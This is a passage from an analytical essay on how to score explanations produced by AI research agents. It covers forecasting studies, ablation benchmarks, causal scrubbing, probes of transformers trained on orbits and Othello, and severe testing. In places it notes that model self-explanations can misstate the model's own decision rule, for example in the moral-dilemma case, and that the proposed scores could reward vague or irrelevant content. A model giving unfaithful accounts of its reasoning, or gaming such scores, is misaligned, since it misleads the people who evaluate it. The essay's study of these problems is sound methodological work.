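The true note removed about two-fifths of the error and the false one added to it, so the forecaster was using the notes. The last column shows that repeated forecasts agreed with each other least when the forecaster had the true note and most when it had the false one, which is another reason not to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

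This makes the null result more informative, but the test was easy because the note settled the one question that mattered and the effect at stake was more than 11 points. Effects in the main studies were much smaller, with a median change of 0.024 on OpenML. On Tox21, repeating the same change to the same method with a different random seed typically gave results 0.014 apart, while the forecasting error was about 0.020. Even with a perfect account of the mechanism, the forecaster could not have predicted the variation caused by the seed. The cases also overlap, since they come from only 12 toxicity tests and 24 datasets, so a modest gain could easily have gone unnoticed. All the forecasts came from one family of models, and a different forecaster might have made better use of the same explanations.

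The donors on Tox21 and in the main OpenML comparison were also very similar to the explanations they replaced. Each donor came from the same dataset and the same planned change, with a different seed. In 27 of the 36 Tox21 pairs, the two results had the same sign. If "larger fragments capture more of the structure around aromatic rings" is a good explanation for one seed, it's a good explanation for the other, so a tie with such a donor is almost no evidence against it. But the agents' explanations showed no confirmed gain over the description either, so the donors' similarity isn't enough to defend them.

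I think the design has a more important limitation, which is easiest to see by comparison with a study in which explanations did help.

### Models that explain their own decisions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of a model's behaviour lets a forecaster predict that behaviour on changed inputs. In one of its seven datasets, a language model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. The forecaster then sees the profile of another real patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain, and predicts what the same model will decide, once without the explanation and once with it. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Five models served as forecasters, including four of the 18.

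The explanations helped for all 18 models. With GPT-5.2, for example, the forecasters' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. Mayne and colleagues divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2 this ratio is 9.55 ÷ 27.5, or about 35 per cent, and the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Meteorologists call ratios of this form skill scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is.

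The study also had a donor control, in which the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

| Family of models | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
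| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues instead that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. The donor results are consistent with a little self-knowledge, but a model with no inside access could provide about nine-tenths of the gain. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in questions about short passages of text. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised a forecaster's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting other models.

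Explanations helped partly by correcting the forecasters' tendency to expect the model to change its answer too often. Without an explanation, Qwen3-32B, one of the forecasters, predicted a change in 38.8 per cent of the cases where the answer had stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 20.4 per cent. Telling the forecasters to expect fewer changes, without giving an explanation, might have achieved some of that reduction.

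The average also hides some bad explanations. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five forecasters were wrong after reading the explanation, though some of them might have been wrong without it. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Moral dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain of the seven datasets, at 6 per cent, and for one Gemma model the explanations made the forecasts substantially worse.

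Stronger forecasters benefited less. Explanations added 11.9 points to the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which started at 65.0 per cent, but only 4.8 points to that of Gemini 3 Flash, which started at 79.4. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations also helped a weaker judge about twice as much as a stronger one. So the same explanation will tend to score lower as forecasters improve. The 28 people in Hong and Roth's study gained even less than the stronger judge. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

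### Why the two results differ

Study size explains some of the difference. With 7,000 pairs of cases, Mayne and colleagues could detect a donor effect of two or three percentage points, which would have been too small to detect with 336 experiments. Their forecasters also had an easier task because they only had to choose between two answers, while Ning and colleagues' forecasters had to predict the size of a change that varied from one seed to the next.

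The things being explained are different too. A model's explanation that it judged a patient mainly by age describes its own decision rule, and the model can make the explanation true by following that rule. A research agent can't make its explanations of the world true in this way. If it predicts that stronger regularisation will help because the model is overfitting, the results may show otherwise.

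The most important factor is probably whether the explanation's author knew something the forecaster did not. In the main studies by Ning and colleagues, the agent and the forecaster were the same model, and both saw the same facts about the starting method and the planned change. The agent had not spent time developing the method or run any experiments that the forecaster had not seen, so the forecaster could have produced much the same reasoning by itself. In the test with the true notes, by contrast, the researchers knew what kind of rule had generated the labels and the forecaster did not. BoxingGym's scientist had likewise seen ten experiments hidden from the novice.

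Extra information can't be the only reason explanations help, because the donor models in the study by Mayne and colleagues had none and their explanations still helped. But those donors were among the largest models in their families, and several of the forecasters were small open models. A strong model's reasoning can help a weaker one even when both have the same facts. Ning and colleagues' main design offered neither extra information nor a stronger model's reasoning, so its null result is little evidence about whether explanations help when an agent that has run several hundred experiments explains them to a forecaster that has seen none.

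Such an agent would probably earn predictive credit, but not necessarily for explaining anything. In a further check on the OpenML cases, Ning and colleagues told the forecaster the actual result of the same experiment run with a different seed. The average error fell by half, from 0.092 to 0.046. No explanation in their main studies reduced the error by nearly as much, even though the forecaster received only a number here, with no mechanism. An agent that wrote "when I tried this before, the gain was 0.03" would earn the same credit, so a high score shows that the text contained useful information, but not whether that information was an explanation.

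## Predicting the results of held-out ablations

The most direct way to test whether an agent knows why its method works is to show it how some combinations of the method's components perform and ask it to predict the rest. A method with four components that can each be on or off has 16 combinations. If the agent has seen the results of ten, the other six are held-out ablations. The forecasters in the last section mostly had only a description to work from, but this agent also has measurements of the same method, so it might predict well just by finding a pattern in the numbers.

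### Conditional effects and interactions

An ablation measures a conditional effect, which is the effect of changing one component while all the others stay at stated settings. Let u(z) be the method's score at settings z, in which component i is off, and let z + i be the same settings with component i on. Then

conditional effect of i at z = u(z + i) − u(z)

Two components interact if the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. The interaction is the effect of i with j on, minus the effect of i with j off:

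interaction of i and j at z = [u(z + i + j) − u(z + j)] − [u(z + i) − u(z)]

If every interaction is zero, the effects add up, so an agent that has measured each component's effect once can predict all 16 scores.

*WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from document search in which the effect of combining options isn't the sum of their separate effects. A program ranks 5,183 documents by how often they contain the words of a query. One option makes the counts binary, so a word counts once however often it appears. Another, the sublinear transform, replaces a count of n with 1 + log n, so a word that appears fifty times counts about five times as much as a word that appears once. The table shows ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting relevant documents near the top.

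| | Raw counts | Binary counts | Effect of binary counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublinear transform off | 0.384 | 0.544 | +0.160 |
| Sublinear transform on | 0.629 | 0.544 | −0.084 |

Binary counts help when the transform is off and hurt when it is on, and the interaction is −0.245. (Effects are calculated from unrounded scores.) An agent that had seen the other three scores and assumed that effects add up would have predicted 0.789 for binary counts with the transform on, far above the actual 0.544.

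The explanation is that the transform changes nothing when every count is one, because 1 + log 1 = 1. The two scores with binary counts must therefore be identical, and they are. An agent that understands this can measure three of the four scores and know the fourth exactly.

This isn't enough to determine why binary counts beat raw counts, or why the transform beats both. Plausibly, raw counts give too much weight to documents that repeat a word. Binary counts and the transform both correct this, but binary counts also discard useful information about how often the word appears. This explanation would need separate tests.

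Reversals like this are common. In 20 of the benchmark's 30 datasets, at least one component helps in some settings and hurts in others, with both effects larger than 5 per cent of the range of scores. In one image-restoration task, for example, a noise filter raised the score by 0.199 with a sharpening step on and lowered it by 0.041 with a blurring step on. The usual ablation table in a machine-learning paper would miss most of this variation, because it shows only the effect of removing each component from the full method. That gives four of the 32 conditional effects for a method with four components, and six of 192 for a method with six.

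### What a statistical fit can predict

WhatWorkedBench has 36 tasks of eight kinds, including classification, forecasting, document retrieval and detecting heartbeats in medical recordings. Each method has four or six components, and the researchers ran every combination in advance. The agent can read the code. It gets the scores with everything off and everything on for free, buys a limited number of others, and then submits a predicted score for every combination. The grader fills in the true scores for the combinations the agent measured, works out all the conditional effects, and calculates

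recovery = 1 − (average error in the effects ÷ average size of the true effects)

with negative values set to zero. An agent that predicted no effect from any component would score zero.

Ning and colleagues also tested statistical methods that use no explanation. One was a regression with a term for each component and each pair of components, which they fitted to ten of the 16 scores. It found the exact best combination in 15 of the 22 four-component tasks, but in 13 of those 15 it got at least one conditional effect wrong by more than 10 per cent of the task's range of scores.

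For example, suppose a method with two components scores 1 with only the first component on, and 0 in every other combination. An agent predicts these scores correctly, except that it expects 0.9 with only the second component on. It still picks the best combination, so an outcome reward would give it full marks, but two of its four predicted effects are off by 0.9 and its recovery is only 0.1.

The regression's average recovery was 0.61, even though it offers no explanation. Some of that recovery required no prediction, because an effect is known exactly once both of its scores have been measured. In one set of runs, agents measured eight scores in addition to the two they were given, which determined about a third of the effects. Filling in every missing score with the average of the measured ones gave a recovery of 0.29 in those runs, so 0.29 is a fairer baseline than zero.

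### Agents against a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a more flexible statistical method. Here it predicts the score of an untested combination from the scores of measured ones, treating combinations as more alike if they differ in fewer components. It uses no information about what the components do. The researchers fitted it to exactly the scores each agent had obtained, so an agent could beat it only by making better use of those scores or by using other information.

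They tested two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, on 12 four-component tasks, with ten of the 16 scores measured.

| Average recovery | Agent's table | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, 12 tasks | 0.816 | 0.669 |
| Pro, the 11 tasks it completed | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| Pro, counting the unfinished task as zero | 0.691 | 0.692 |

Flash beat the Gaussian process on 11 of the 12 tasks, but the Gaussian process reached about four-fifths of Flash's score without any explanation. A high ablation score by itself is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

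Flash's advantage is harder to explain. Flash could read the code, but it could also have chosen a better statistical method. To check this, the researchers compared its tables with the best of three statistical fits for each task, which they picked after seeing the answers. Flash was still ahead by 0.095 on average, so the choice of fit probably doesn't fully explain the advantage. However, the benchmark doesn't grade explanations, and Flash may have relied on general experience of how such options behave.

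In earlier runs on six datasets, the Gaussian process recovered about 0.08 more than Flash with ten scores measured. In that study, every agent that submitted a table produced it with one of two ready-made regressions, so anything the agent had learned from the code could affect only which scores it chose to measure. This may also be why hiding the code and the components' names made no consistent difference in the six-component tasks. Agents with the full information recovered 0.01 more on average in one set of runs and 0.05 less in another.

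### Rules read from the code

Four of the tasks with six components allow a cleaner test, because their code makes some options inactive in certain settings. For example, an option that widens a blurring filter does nothing when the filter is off. In the retrieval task, the rule about binary counts means that only 48 of the 64 combinations can differ. In one image-restoration task, two such rules reduce the number to 36.

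When the researchers asked Flash to list inactive options before it requested any scores, it found every one, even in runs where it hadn't been given these rules. But the regression tables it then submitted contradicted the rules. Its predictions for combinations it had correctly identified as equivalent differed by about a tenth of the task's range on average. When the researchers corrected the tables so that equivalent combinations shared a score, average recovery rose from 0.338 to 0.507 without any new measurements.

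Flash did much better when it wrote the predictions itself. Seven of the eight tables of predictions it wrote obeyed every rule. The researchers also gave the Gaussian process the rules and the same 22 measured scores that Flash had.

| Average recovery, four tasks | First set of runs | Second set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.509 | 0.350 |
| Gaussian process with the rules | 0.666 | 0.535 |
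| Flash's own table | 0.710 | 0.617 |

The first two rows differ only in the rules, so the improvement comes from the rules. They could also account for roughly three-quarters of Flash's lead over the plain Gaussian process. This is good evidence that understanding a method can improve predictions beyond a statistical fit.

But these rules are an unusually easy kind of understanding, because they follow with certainty from the code and concern only changes that have no effect. None of them apply to the four-component tasks, so Flash's advantage there must come from something else. A claim such as "binary counts stop repeated words from dominating" is closer to what people usually mean by an explanation, but the benchmark has no comparable test of whether adding such a claim would improve a fit. The scores also come from one random seed and one data split, so some of the effects may be accidents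 that no general explanation would predict.

Explanations should help most where statistical fits do badly. On eight tasks in heartbeat detection or predicting missing links in a network, the pairwise regression and the Gaussian process each recovered only about 0.04 when fitted to 20 scores. Several of these tasks had large interactions among three or more components, which probably made them hard to fit. Flash still did worse than a statistical fit. With 32 scores, it averaged 0.303 on the six tables it completed, while a Gaussian process fitted to the same scores averaged 0.455.

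### Language models as forecasters of experiments

A language model can also use what it already knows about machine learning to forecast an experiment before anyone has measured a related one. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well five recent models do this. Three of the models proposed 288 changes to working solutions for eight past Kaggle competitions, which are public machine learning contests. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and for the other half to be plausible but worsen it. Each model also wrote the code for the changes it proposed, and the researchers ran each change once.

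Each forecaster saw the competition, the current code and score, the proposed change and the new code, and predicted the new score. This setup is close to a description baseline, although some proposals included a motivation. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 proposed changes. The main measure, R², is 1 if the predicted score changes rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

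| Forecaster | R², lowest reasoning setting | R², highest reasoning setting | Direction correct, highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | little different | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | little different | 0.13 | 69% |

These forecasters predicted direction much better than those in the last section, which only matched the accuracy of always predicting improvement. Here, a little over half of the changes made the score worse, so always guessing the same direction would have scored far below 82 per cent. But the task may have been easier, because changes that a model designed to fail could be easier to recognise than failed attempts at improvement. Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying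 dog breeds.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But a good forecaster that can't tell which changes will have large effects should make moderate predictions, so some of this underestimation is to be expected. Dividing R² by the slope of the fitted line, which was 0.61 for Opus 5.5, gives the average size of the real changes relative to the predicted ones. For Opus 5.5, the real changes were about 80 per cent as large as predicted. By this measure, its predictions were slightly too large, and the other four models overestimated by more.

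### What a strong forecaster leaves to explain

As in the last section, the same explanation adds less for a stronger forecaster. An explanation that raised every forecaster's R² to 0.60 would add 0.47 for Kimi K3 but only 0.11 for Opus 5.5. No explanation could raise R² to 1, because some of the remaining variation is noise. The researchers ran each change only once, so they can't tell how much.

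More reasoning has a similar effect. If a test used Opus 5.5 at its lowest reasoning setting, an explanation might raise the model's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 just by stating what the model could have worked out at its highest setting. A fair test should therefore let the forecaster reason at length before it receives the explanation.

Records of past experiments can improve forecasts even more than extra reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models, each giving the change made and the measured result. They asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast new experiments in five of the same research settings, with and without the earlier records. The records raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the model scored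 0.89 with the records at its lowest reasoning effort, while its best score without them was 0.65.

An explanation from an agent that has run hundreds of experiments should therefore have to beat a forecaster that has seen the same results. Otherwise, it can earn credit just for passing on those results.

The language model did make better use of the records than two simple statistical methods, whose average correlations were 0.56 and 0.60. One example from a harder test, in which the records came only from other research settings, suggests why. The proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. One of the statistical methods predicted a gain of 0.018 because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But this setting already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted a loss of 0.035 without any records.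 The example shows how a statistical fit can go wrong when the same change has a different effect in a new setting, but Wang and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model's background knowledge helps.

### Deriving the ablations from the explanation

In all of these tests, the forecaster's own knowledge can be mistaken for the explanation's contribution. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) avoids this by deriving the ablations directly from the explanation, which is a hypothesis about how a trained neural network computes its output. The hypothesis has to specify which of the network's activations (the internal values it computes) can be swapped for others without changing the network's behaviour.

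For example, suppose a network reads three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Someone proposes that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, replacing part A's activation on one input with its activation on the other won't change the decision. Neither will replacing part C's activation with its activation on any other input.

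The algorithm picks random replacements and makes all the permitted swaps at once. The prediction is always that the network will perform as well as before. The rule about binary counts gives the same kind of prediction, because it implies that switching the sublinear transform on or off won't change the ranking.

Redwood Research reported the result as the share of performance that survives the swaps. For a small network that checked whether parentheses were balanced, 100 per cent meant its normal performance and 0 per cent its performance against shuffled labels. Two partial accounts of how this network worked preserved 88 and 84 per cent, and a more detailed account that combined them preserved 72 per cent. The researchers also studied induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. A simple account of induction preserved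 only 35 per cent, but one that allowed for several more routes by which information could travel preserved 86 per cent.

These percentages don't measure an explanation's quality on their own. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail, while the hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits almost no swaps and passes easily. If this score were used as a reward, it would favour vague explanations unless something else rewarded detail.

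A false hypothesis can also pass. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, give an example with two binary digits, where the correct answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The network outputs the first digit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second digit. On that hypothesis the first digit is irrelevant, so the test replaces it at random. This changes which answers the network gets right, but it is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking individual inputs as well as the average, which would expose the error here.

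Other limits are harder to remove. The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and several explanations can pass the same tests. It also allows a swap only when two inputs match exactly on the relevant feature, so it works poorly for quantities that vary continuously.

Some months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret scores in the middle of the range. Another remark from the authors, in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, described the method as a way to compute a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can still make a true prediction. It seems better to see the method this way than as a measure of how much of a network someone has explained.

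Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months later, partly because its explanations had scored so poorly. One author later gave three reasons why few people had built on the method: it is awkward to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers put little effort into checking whether their explanations match what the network does. Other researchers did adopt its way of replacing activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to test explanations of this kind.

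*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives such tests confidence intervals that remain valid even if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops early. The paper also requires researchers to state how they choose the swaps, because the score depends on the choice of experiments, as it did with the invented regularisation trick. For example, an explanation may hold up when researchers swap each internal variable with a probability of 0.1 but fail when the probability is 0.5.

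Another approach is to use the explanation to predict something new about the whole model, which is close to what one of Redwood's authors recommended after the difficulties with interpreting scores. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using a small language model trained on computer code. They worked out that the model decides whether to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model fail. The model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability that the researchers had not analysed. This was a favourable case, since they had chosen the task partly because its mechanism looked simple. But they derived the prediction from the mechanism and tested it on inputs they had not used to work out that mechanism.

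## Predicting transfer to new settings and conditions of failure

The held-out ablations in WhatWorkedBench used the same data and components as experiments the agent had already seen, but in new combinations, so a Gaussian process could predict many of them. An agent that knows why its method works should also be able to predict results in settings nobody has measured, including those where the method should stop working.

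### Why distant tests separate better

Suppose someone repeats the regularisation experiment with 10 per cent more training images. The agent that only reported a gain of 1.2 points predicts 1.2 again, and the agent with the overfitting explanation predicts perhaps 1.15. If the gain varies by 0.2 points between random seeds, the result can't show which prediction is better.

With ten times the data, only the second agent's explanation supports a specific prediction. It implies that little overfitting is left to reduce, so the gain should be close to zero. If the first agent still predicts 1.2, the two predictions now differ by about six times the variation between seeds.

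A more careful curve fitter would be harder to detect. Suppose it has measured a gain of 1.2 points with the original data and 0.9 points with twice as much. Many rules fit both results exactly.

| Rule | Gain with 1.5 times the data | Gain with 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.3 points each time the original amount is added | 1.05 | −1.50 |
| Falls by 0.3 points with every doubling | 1.02 | 0.20 |
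| Falls by a quarter with every doubling | 1.01 | 0.46 |

Between the two measurements, the rules' predictions agree to within 0.04 points because the data constrain them. At ten times the data, they differ by almost two points. The overfitting explanation supports the last rule, under which the gain approaches zero without crossing it. But an agent that picked this rule arbitrarily would predict just as well, so one correct prediction far outside the measured range doesn't prove understanding.

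How distant a test is from the original setting depends on which factors are relevant in the explanations. Replacing photographs of dogs with photographs of cars changes every image, but if the subject plays no role in either explanation, both predict the same result. Changing only the model's size may be a much more distant test. A theorem also links knowledge of causes to predictions that stay correct under many such changes.

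### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Planetary motion is an example of good predictions that don't transfer. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravity predicts the same orbits, but it can also be used to calculate things that the ellipses alone can't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

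The team then fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further on a new task) to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team supplied 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and the transformer predicted the rest badly. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well from equally few examples.

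In a larger experiment, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the transformer's predicted forces. They ran the search on five samples of simulated systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When the team gave the simple method the true state of each system, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

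Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. I think the changing formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look. The five samples were random draws from the same test set, so I see no obvious reason why the transformer would treat them differently, and a formula search will give unstable answers whenever the predictions contain large errors. A safer conclusion is that the predicted forces don't follow any simple law.

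### The inductive bias probe

The team's more general test doesn't depend on forces. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data allow several. If the transformer has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should prefer rules that depend on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

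1. The researchers create 100 small datasets of 100 orbits each. Each dataset labels its orbits with a different simple function of the state.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset.
3. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new orbits.
4. For each pair of new orbits, the researchers measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. They repeat the process with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and check whether the transformer treats the same pairs as similar.

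The probe checks only whether the transformer generalises in a way that the state would allow. It doesn't grade individual predictions for accuracy, because 100 examples are compatible with many functions. The transformer did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team also applied the probe to the board game Othello. Five kinds of network learned to continue records of games, and nearly all the moves they chose were legal. Yet in the probe they tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves exactly right. These results suggest that the networks learned only as much about the board as their training required. A score for explanations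 will probably also reward only as much of the mechanism as the tests require.

Networks that did better on the probe also did better on new tasks about the board, such as working out which colour had more pieces. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, but they come from only five kinds of network.

### From ellipses to forces

The probe shows that the transformer failed, but not why. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to three features of the transformer's design.

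One problem was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary, so the network had no information at the start that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, its internal map of the coordinates was rough (an R² of 0.86), which made it hard to work out the distances that gravity depends on.

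Giving the network ordinary numbers fixed the map but caused small errors to build up from one predicted step to the next, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors.

With both fixes, the network predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting ellipses. The remaining feature was how many past positions it could take as input. To find out what the network was computing, Liu and colleagues checked how accurately they could read different quantities from its internal activations.

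| Quantity read from the network (R²) | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The Keplerian network, which fitted ellipses, predicted the orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two. A score based on more orbits of the same kind would therefore have favoured the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data. That seems plausible for Newton's law itself, which also covers a planet pulled by two stars, but a network that has only learned the pull of a single sun might fail there too.

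The result says less about discovery than the title suggests. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. With so little to go on, the network had few alternatives to computing a force, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the effect of the force. To predict an orbit from two positions, a network has to compute something very close to that last term.

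### Pricing a predicted failure

An explanation should also predict where a method fails. In Eulig's detector study, the agents that attributed a sharper first burst of light to electrons could not have predicted that their measure would stop working at 25 metres.

Some predicted failures are useless for scoring an explanation. An agent could correctly predict that its regularisation trick will add nothing if the learning rate, the size of each training step, is a thousand times too high. Almost any method would fail at that rate, so a forecaster would make the same prediction without seeing the explanation.

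One way to price a predicted failure is to compare the probability that a forecaster gives it with the explanation, p, and without it, q:

credit if the failure occurs = log₂(p/q)

credit if it does not = log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The credit is the forecast's logarithmic score minus the baseline forecast's, measured in bits. A forecast earns one bit if it gives what happened twice the probability that the baseline did. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, and subtracting the baseline's score keeps it proper because the baseline is already fixed.

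| Predicted failure | Without explanation | With explanation | Credit if it occurs | Credit if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate a thousand times too high | 99% | 99.9% | 0.01 | −3.3 |
| Model that underfits | 10% | 80% | 3.0 | −2.2 |

The prediction about the learning rate scores almost nothing, and the one about underfitting scores 3 bits. Like predictive credit, these scores depend on the forecaster. If a better-informed forecaster already gave the second failure a 60 per cent chance, the same prediction would score only 0.4 bits.

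This score rewards the agent for predicting surprising failures, even ones that have nothing to do with its explanation. Suppose the agent noticed during development that its code crashes when the number of images is odd. A forecaster who hasn't seen the code might give this a 1 per cent chance. If the agent adds the fact to its explanation and the forecast rises to 99 per cent, the agent gets 6.6 bits, more than twice as much as for its insight about underfitting.

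### Risky predictions and severe tests

The idea of giving more credit to surprising predictions owes a lot to Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) argued that a confirmation should count only if people "unenlightened by the theory" would have expected a different result. His example was Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, which astronomers tested during the eclipse of 1919. Popper added in a footnote that classical physics already accounted for about half of the bending, so a careful grader would credit only the other half. He also complained that soothsayers make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

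van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, illustrate the value of precision with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. Of the roughly one billion patterns of wet and dry days in a 30-day month, 4,060 fit the first prediction and only one fits the second. If every pattern were equally likely, a correct prediction would be worth 18 bits for the first theory and 30 for the second.

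But some patterns are more likely than others. If Turin has three days of rain in most months, anyone could make the first prediction without a theory, so it should earn very little credit. Vanpaemel, whose account van Dongen and colleagues discuss, therefore requires that a severe test rule out plausible outcomes, not merely possible ones.

A common objection to Popper, known as the Duhem thesis, is that a scientist can always blame a failed prediction on some other assumption. Popper accepted changing another assumption to save a theory if the change led to new predictions that could fail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his example was Uranus, which did not follow the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846.

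A more important objection for a scoring scheme is Popper's claim that passing tests never makes a theory more likely to be true. If he was right, a high score gives a developer no reason to expect the explanation to hold on the next dataset, which is the main reason for wanting a high score. Anyone who relies on the scores this way has to accept some form of inductive reasoning that Popper rejected.

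The philosopher Deborah Mayo used statistics to develop the idea of a severe test. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2026) requires that the data agree with a hypothesis and that the hypothesis would probably not have passed so well if it were false. In her example, water from a plant should be no hotter than 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 100 readings average 152, with a standard error of 1. The severity with which a claim passes is the probability of an average no higher than 152 if the claim were only just false.

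| Claim about the true temperature | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 |

The data are good evidence that the water is above 150 degrees but poor evidence that it is above 153. The prediction about the learning rate does not meet Mayo's requirement, because the method would have failed there even if the overfitting explanation were false.

Van Dongen and colleagues object that this measure ignores context. A reading of 152 gives "above 153" a severity of 0.16 whether the normal temperature is 150 degrees or 100, although the reading would be alarming in the second case. Mayo replies that such a large jump would suggest a broken instrument, and that fitting the data better than a hopeless rival is weak evidence for a hypothesis in any case. For example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" but hardly tests the claim that 90 per cent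 are white. I think Mayo is right that a reading of 152 isn't good evidence that the water is above 153, though it may be a good reason to shut the plant down.

Severity is harder to apply to explanations written in words. Someone would have to know how often the overfitting explanation would pass if it were false, and it could be false in countless ways. The statistician Christian Robert has a related complaint in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), writing that he has no idea how the principle would apply to more complex models. The score in bits avoids this problem by using a forecaster's judgement instead of a calculated error rate, but it is only as good as that judgement.

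Testing an explanation one part at a time has its own weakness. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) reports an objection by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues that a theory can become less probable as more of its local hypotheses pass severe tests. For example, if ten independent parts each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent.

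### Who should choose the tests

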